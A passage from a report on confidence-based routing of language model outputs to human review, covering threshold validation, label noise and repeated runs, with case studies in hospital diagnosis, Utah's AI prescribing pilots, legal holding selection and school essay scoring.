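The same cut-off had reached at least 81% on the development half, so nearly all of the five-point margin disappeared on new cases. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points to qualify, which would have raised its review share to 32.0%, more than GPT-5.5 needed. A very low review share can therefore mean that the cut-off happened to suit the cases the team used to choose it.

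A failure of this kind means that 375 cases were too few to rule out a reliability below 76% for GLM-5.2. Its reliability could still be 76% or higher. More test cases might have allowed the same policy to qualify, or shown clearly that it should not.

### Choosing the cut-off on the test cases

People most often overstate a policy's performance by choosing the cut-off on the same cases they use to measure it. Sun, Sun and Geng tried 200 cut-offs on their test data and reported the highest coverage that kept errors within a set limit. They say this is an upper limit on what an operator could achieve, but a reader who sees only the coverage figure might expect to match it.

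Testing on separate cases reveals the problem but doesn't remove it. Across 31 targets and 16 systems, only 46% of READY's policies qualified when the cut-off just met the target on the development half, while 95% qualified with the five-point margin. The methods for certifying a threshold calculate such a margin from the number of marked outputs instead of fixing it in advance.

If a team changes the cut-off, the prompt, the signal or the definition of an error after seeing a failed test, the test cases become development cases. READY then requires new test cases for the next attempt.

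### Outcomes that nobody has established

In daily use, a hospital mostly learns about the outputs it checks. In the worked policy, 64 of the 300 checked outputs (21%) are wrong, compared with 1% of accepted outputs and 15% of all outputs. If the hospital hears about accepted errors only through complaints, and two of the six errors lead to a complaint, it will calculate a selective risk of 0.3% instead of 1%.

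Leaving out the unknown cases assumes that they resemble the known ones. Suppose the hospital knows the outcome of 500 of its 600 accepted outputs, and five of those 500 are wrong. Selective risk could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the other 100 are all right, to 17.5%, if they are all wrong.

Research has the same problem when researchers verify only some answers. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a panel verified selected answers to mathematics problems, and the share of answers eligible for verification varied between settings. The paper warns that accuracy after verification does not represent the full sample. It recommends disclosing which answers were sent for verification and also reporting the score before verification.

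Random audits of accepted outputs solve part of this problem, but a team also needs a random sample of rejected outputs to calculate the false rejection rate. In the worked policy, finding ten right answers among 50 sampled rejections would suggest that about 20 in every 100 rejected outputs were right.

### Faulty reference labels

Errors in the reference labels distort measured selective risk most when the true risk is low. Suppose the true risk is 1% and 2% of the labels for the 600 accepted outputs are wrong at random. About 12 correct outputs are then counted as errors, and measured selective risk is about 3%.

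Biased correctness labels can also make a poor signal look good. If an automatic scorer tends to mark long answers wrong, a summed token score, which is also lower for long answers, will seem to detect errors when it is partly detecting length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proved that shared biases of this kind distort AUROC rankings, and found the effect in tests of seven ways of scoring answers. Language model judges were the least affected by length.

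Each label in READY is the majority verdict of three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) that had the full criteria for the case. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the 16 systems tested, so if either made the same error as another labelling model, that error could count as the right answer.

Clinicians checked 70 majority verdicts and agreed with 91%, including all 46 on which the models were unanimous. They disputed a quarter of the sampled verdicts on which the models split two to one. The models split this way on 183 of the 750 cases, so at the same rate about 46 labels, or 6% of the total, would be in doubt. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the full benchmark, but it led Claude Opus 5 by only half a percentage point, far too little to rank them with this many labels in doubt.

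### Repeated runs and similar cases

Running a model several times on the same case shows how consistent it is but adds little evidence about new cases. If a team runs *n* cases *k* times each, and the results of repeated runs have a correlation of ρ, the runs are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 60 cases, five runs each and ρ = 0.8, the 300 runs are worth about 71 cases. A team that found no errors and treated the runs as independent would claim support for an error limit of 1% by the rule of three. If each case simply gives the same result every time, the 60 cases support a limit of only about 5%.

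READY therefore keeps all runs of a case together. If the claim is meant to extend to new patients or sites, it also keeps together cases that share a patient or site. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* likewise calculates its margins of error by resampling whole questions.

Cases of the same type can also resemble one another. The 750 cases are 30 examples of each of 25 audit questions, and average accuracy ranged from 91.7% on the easiest question to 37.1% on the hardest. READY's lower limits assume that the cases are independent, which is reasonable for further cases of the same 25 questions, but the limits give much less assurance about new questions.

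The error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Chatrath and colleagues selected cases to include enough likely "yes", "no" and "indeterminate" verdicts, so a hospital with mostly straightforward records would have a different error rate and would probably need a different cut-off. A good average can also hide a task at which the model fails. In *The Checking Problem*, an open-weight model was right 92.7% of the time over all tasks but only 31.9% when reconciling accounts. It did about as well as chance at deciding whether an account balanced, and worse at finding the amount of the discrepancy. A bank that used it for reconciliation would need a separate table of accepted, checked and rejected outputs for that task.

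## Results in medicine, law and schools

### A diagnosis agent on a hospital's own computers

Hospitals that keep patient records on their own computers cannot use most commercial language models. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested models that a hospital can run itself, and looked for a signal that shows which of their diagnoses are safe to accept. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. It simulates a visit to an emergency department:

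1. One language model plays the patient, using the complaint and medical history from a real, de-identified record.
2. Another model, the diagnosis agent, asks questions and orders examinations, blood tests and scans. It receives the results from the record as text.
3. Within ten turns, the agent submits one diagnosis and its reasons.

The main test used 551 cases from one Boston hospital, covering seven conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia. The best local model, Qwen-3.5, got 90.0% of cases right, compared with 90.7% for the cloud-based GPT-5.2. To study reliability, Zhang and colleagues used another open model, GLM-4.5-Air, which got 499 of the 551 cases right.

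The most useful signal came from repeating the whole visit five times. A small program turns each diagnosis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *e*ᵢ is the vector for run *i*, and cos is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. Five runs give ten pairs. Two diagnoses that differ only slightly in wording count as nearly the same, so nobody has to group the diagnoses first.

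Agreement had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the average token probability of the diagnosis. Counting hedging words such as "may" and "possible" in the agent's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.792. The share of medical terms in the reasoning scored 0.426, so heavy use of these terms did not indicate a correct diagnosis.

With an agreement threshold of 0.90, the agent would handle 272 cases by itself and get three of them wrong. The other 279 would go to a doctor, who would find an error in about one in six. With token probability at its strictest reported threshold, the agent would also get about three cases wrong but would handle only 124 by itself.

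Five runs use about five times as many tokens as one. More runs reduced the errors, but at a rising price:

| Runs per case | Cases accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Accuracy of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 285 | 51.7% | 7 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 272 | 49.4% | 3 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 255 | 46.3% | 1 | 99.6% |

Going from three runs to five took 1,102 extra simulated visits and prevented four errors, or about 275 visits per error prevented. That figure rose to nearly 1,400 when going from five runs to ten. With so few errors, some of these differences may be due to chance. Three errors in 272 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8% at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the threshold on separate cases from the same hospital.

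### Disputed diagnoses

Some diagnoses counted as the agent's errors may have been correct. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases and, in 4.4% of those, accepted the agent's diagnosis although it differed from the one in the hospital record. In one case the agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty pouches on the colon, which matched the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis instead.

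The marking was also imperfect. A language model judged whether each diagnosis matched the record, and it disagreed with the physicians about the agent's diagnosis in 14 of the 181 cases (7.7%). That is seven times the measured error rate among accepted cases. The disagreements are probably concentrated in doubtful cases, which the threshold mostly sends to a doctor, but the labels are not reliable enough to support a figure as precise as 98.9%.

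### Missing histories, other cases and older patients

A real patient may be confused or unable to speak. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues removed the complaint and history from the patient model's instructions, so that it made up its symptoms. The agent could still order tests, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%.

Agreement between runs, which had an AUROC of 0.875, also fell sharply, so a fixed threshold would have sent many more cases to doctors. The other signals gave much less warning. For pneumonia, token probability rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy fell.

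The results were weaker on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases from published case reports across ten groups of specialties. Qwen-3.5 got 72.2% of these right, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.719. The best threshold that Zhang and colleagues tried gave 89.9% accuracy at 32.0% coverage, or about 32 errors among 317 accepted cases. This error rate is roughly nine times as high as in the main test.

Running the agent repeatedly could not reveal some of these errors. In one case the agent kept diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient's high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. In others it named the urgent problem the patient arrived with, while the reference answer was a cause that doctors identified only after later tests.

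A hospital can't simply copy a threshold set elsewhere. At a threshold of 0.85, changing the embedding model raised the share of cases accepted from 62.6% to 73.9%, but the accepted cases were no more accurate. Sampling settings also changed the results, so each installation needs its own labelled cases to set the threshold.

The models were less accurate for older patients than for younger adults on both of the study's sets of hospital cases. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether harder cases, poorer records or bias in the models caused the difference. A threshold that is safe on average may be too lenient for the oldest patients, who are also the most likely to be harmed by a wrong diagnosis. A hospital would therefore want to measure selective risk for them separately.

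### An earlier test on older patients' drugs

Agreement between repeated answers helped less in an earlier study. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 626 drugs taken by 92 older emergency patients, asking which drugs the patients might stop taking. GPT-4o first decided whether any of 81 expert criteria concerned a drug, and then whether those criteria applied to the patient.

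GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.86 on finding criteria but only 0.58 on applying them, measured against medical students' judgements. It recommended stopping 11.6% of the drugs, while the students recommended stopping 1.9%, so more than half of its recommendations were false alarms by the students' standard. That standard is unreliable, since two students who judged the same 75 drugs often disagreed at this step, but emergency physicians who settled the disputes found similar problems.

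Socrates and colleagues then let GPT-4o defer its least confident decisions. They took five answers to each question and weighted them by stated confidence. F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 for applying the criteria and from 0.85 to 0.88 for finding them, depending on how many decisions GPT-4o deferred. Its confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when the recommendation was wrong.

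The type of error may explain why deferral did so little. GPT-4o recommended stopping a diuretic because the patient had a history of kidney disease, although it had not seen the current blood values that the criterion depends on. A model often repeats such an assumption, and then all five answers agree. At least one recommendation, to stop a blood thinner in a patient with a recent clot, could have done serious harm. Socrates and colleagues suggest that a model could find the relevant criteria and leave the decision on each drug to a clinician. This would divide the work according to the step at which the model fails, so it would not require a confidence score.

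### Utah's prescribing pilots

Patients in Utah already receive prescriptions that an AI system has authorised or recommended. The state can suspend some of its rules so that a company can test such a system. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has offered $4 renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on a personal website. In October, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its system to issue new prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

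Both pilots reduce physician review in stages. The renewal figures come from Nonalgorithmic and, for the last stage, from the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The acne figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Physician review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
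| Soon afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| On a sample | About 10% | Weekly sample |

Under fixed rules, some cases must go to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic's system must refer any case that falls outside its guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. The system may not renew controlled substances or change a treatment. Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments that are applied to the skin, and it does not cover severe acne. These stakes conditions limit the harm an error can do, however accurate the system is.

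In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. If the rate of disagreement stayed the same in the last stage, reviewing a 10% sample would catch six or seven of those 65, and the other 58 or so would go out without review.

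Most disputed renewals may be harmless. After about three months, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page described the reported disagreements as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and the office had received no reports of serious incidents. However, by the rule of three, 250 renewals without serious harm show only that the rate of serious harm is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

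Nonalgorithmic notes that Doctronic has publicly cited a higher agreement rate of 97%. However, agreement with reviewers is a weak measure of safety. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's cases work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They may also have followed some wrong recommendations, as doctors did in the experiments on automation bias. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to act by itself, and that a refill request can give a doctor the chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who only checks whether the renewal was reasonable might also miss the patient's decline.

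In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason does not apply to the later stages, which Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, criticises for making human review occasional instead of continuous.

Actual use has been modest. Nonalgorithmic reports, from data that journalists obtained, that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is less than 26%, far below the 72% it had recommended for renewal in the early months.

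### Choosing a legal authority

American courts often cite an earlier case and add its holding (the legal point that the case decided) in brackets. Each question in CaseHOLD, a public dataset, shows such a citation with the holding removed and gives five holdings to choose from. A lawyer's search results may not include the right case, so Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

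When no holding was correct, the six generative models still chose one in 38% to 86% of cases. The table shows some of these models alongside decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
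| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| The Decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. The Decider seldom chose "none", but its probability for that option separated questions with a right answer from those without one better than Jev's did (AUROC 0.887 against 0.784). A team could therefore make the Decider more cautious by using that probability, instead of its top choice, to decide when to reject a question.

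Stated confidence would have given little warning of wrong answers. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 60% of the cases where none was right, with an average stated confidence of 91%. A cut-off of 90% still removed many of these wrong choices, but finding such a cut-off requires examples with known answers.

Demir's agreement rule accepts Gemini's answer only when the Decider chooses the same option. The rule cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions but raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. A review is needless when a person is sent a question that did have a right holding on the list. The extra model added about 1% to the cost.

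These percentages make the rule look safer than a lawyer would find it, because Demir counts a question with no right holding as correctly handled whenever the policy flags it. The reported figures imply that the rule cites a holding in roughly 56% to 65% of questions, and that 14% to 17% of those citations are wrong. For Gemini alone, about 24% of the citations are wrong.

### How much worse a wrong citation is

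Demir scores each policy by

$$k\times\text{wrong citations}+\text{needless reviews}$$

where *k* is how many needless reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. The table applies this to 100 questions. The last row adds a policy that Demir did not test, in which a person checks everything and makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
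| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Gemini, if the Decider agrees | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| A person checks everything | 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Of the three options, Gemini alone is best only if *k* is below about 1.1. The agreement rule is best from there up to about 6, and checking everything is best above that. If a lookup takes a lawyer ten minutes, checking everything becomes better than the agreement rule once a wrong citation does more damage than wasting about an hour of work.

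Stricter thresholds give policies between the last two rows. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and let wrong citations through in at most about 2% of questions. Demir knows of no measured value of *k*, and the value would differ between a rough internal memo and an appeal brief.

The dataset covers only one way authority can be missing. A case might also be overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist. The models may also be recalling famous cases. When Demir showed Gemini the citation without the surrounding passage, it still chose the right holding 74% of the time. But replacing all the names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by no more than 5.7 percentage points, so memory does not explain most of their results.

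### Court rules on checking citations

American courts increasingly demand that people check every citation, which leaves lawyers little room to accept one unread. As of October 2026, Demir lists the following rules and decisions:

- California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. This rule took effect in September 2025 and concerns the courts' own use.
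- The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, but the bar had not adopted the change.
- The Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to rules under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.
- Appeal courts have punished unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar. Demir cites *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) and *Whiting v. City of Athens* (a federal appeal court, 2026), and draws from *Noland* the duty to read and verify every authority, whatever its source.

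This duty also applies to specialist software. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted using unchecked legal propositions from an AI tool made by Westlaw, a legal research service.

A routing policy is still useful under such rules because it can set the order in which outputs are read. A lawyer with 40 citations to check could start with those on which two models disagree, which leaves more time to replace any that turn out to be wrong. The policy can also stop a research tool from showing doubtful citations.

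### Scoring pupils' explanations

Schools were using a scoring program's confidence to decide who marks an essay long before language models existed. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, an older scoring program, sends essays to human markers when its confidence is low, according to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026). Burleigh, of the education non-profit Khan Academy, tested a version in which the second marker is a larger language model.

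The study used 1,200 conversations in which a chatbot asked high-school pupils to explain their reasoning on one of four mathematics problems. A model made 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a pupil had shown a particular piece of understanding. Three trained experts also made each decision, and their majority view counted as correct.

A small model marks each conversation and gives a probability that its mark is correct. If the probability is below a threshold, a larger model from the same company marks the conversation from scratch. The small models were right on 88.2% to 91.7% of decisions and the large ones on 91.0% to 92.9%. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 75% of decisions, so the table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The costs are calculated from the reported prices and the share of decisions sent to the large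 model.

| Small and large model | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, large alone | Kappa, combined | Share sent to large model | Combined cost per 1,000 decisions | Saving against large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% | $2.27 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% | $3.54 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% | $1.09 | 81% |

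Burleigh concludes that the quality of the small model's confidence determines whether such a system works. Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 100%, and even at a threshold of 0.99, just 13% of its decisions went to the larger model.

The table supports this only in part. The Gemini pair had the worst signal, but it closed about 60% of the gap between its small and large models, while the Claude pair closed about half. Burleigh's criterion was a kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, which was easier for the Claude pair because its small model was only 0.036 away to begin with. In one comparison, choosing a good small model also mattered more than routing. Haiku alone, at $1.64 per 1,000 decisions, scored higher than the GPT pair and cost less than half as much.

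Speed may matter more than price to pupils waiting for the chatbot's next question. The Claude pair's median response time was 2.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for Opus alone. But one response in 20 took at least 8.2 seconds, because doubtful cases go through both models in turn. Pupils who give unclear explanations would presumably wait longest.

### Whether confidence follows human difficulty

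The experts split two to one on 213 of the 2,100 decisions and took longer over those. All three small models were less confident on the split decisions. Haiku's confidence averaged 83% on split decisions and 91% on unanimous ones. It also tended to be lower when the experts took longer, with a rank correlation of −0.43. The correlation was weaker for GPT-5.4 nano (−0.27) and Flash-Lite (−0.18).

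Burleigh warns that the models may simply be reacting to something that also slows people down, such as a long conversation. The cause matters little for routing as long as it stays the same. But if pupils in another school write longer answers, a model that reacts to length would send too many of those answers to the larger model.

Confidence predicted errors much less well within the split decisions, where Haiku's AUROC fell to 0.620. A larger model may not settle these cases either, because the experts disagreed on the answer. A teacher might do better to reword the marking criterion, and Burleigh suggests that criteria with persistently low confidence might be worth revising.

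### Comparing the three fields

| | Diagnosis | Legal citation | School scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | The diagnosis differs from the hospital record | The holding is not the one the court gave | The mark differs from the majority of three experts |
| Who checks doubtful outputs | A doctor | A lawyer | A larger model |
| What a missed error can cause | Wrong or late treatment | A misleading filing, and sanctions | A wrong mark on an interim test |
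| Share accepted without a check | 49% | About 56% to 65% | 93% |

The school system is the easiest to justify because sending a decision to Claude Opus costs about one cent and a wrong mark on an interim test can be corrected later. A doctor's or lawyer's time costs far more per case, but a missed error also does far more harm, so the acceptable error rate among accepted outputs is much lower. The legal rule's error rate of 14% to 17% is about as high as the orthopaedic rule's and would be far too high for a filing. However, the legal rule's test was unusually hard because Demir had removed the right answer from nearly a third of the questions.

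All three studies replayed stored cases, and only Burleigh measured how well the check worked. On the 139 decisions Opus received, it agreed with the experts much better than Haiku did, but its kappa was only 0.471. In the other two studies, nobody reviewed the doubtful cases. If doctors caught 80% of the 49 wrong diagnoses sent to them, about ten would remain. Together with the three wrong diagnoses accepted without review, that would make about 13 errors in 551 cases.

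Clinicians might also behave differently once a system handles half of the cases without them. They would see mostly doubtful cases and might come to trust the system on the rest without checking. Zhang and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow new patients, to measure the effects on doctors' reliance on the system, their workload and patient safety. The randomised trials that gave doctors ChatGPT's advice covered part of this question, but they used written cases and left every decision to the doctor.

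Utah's pilots involve real patients, so they could supply some of the missing evidence. The results so far are mainly agreement rates and incident reports. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases, when physicians will review fewer of the prescriptions before they go out.
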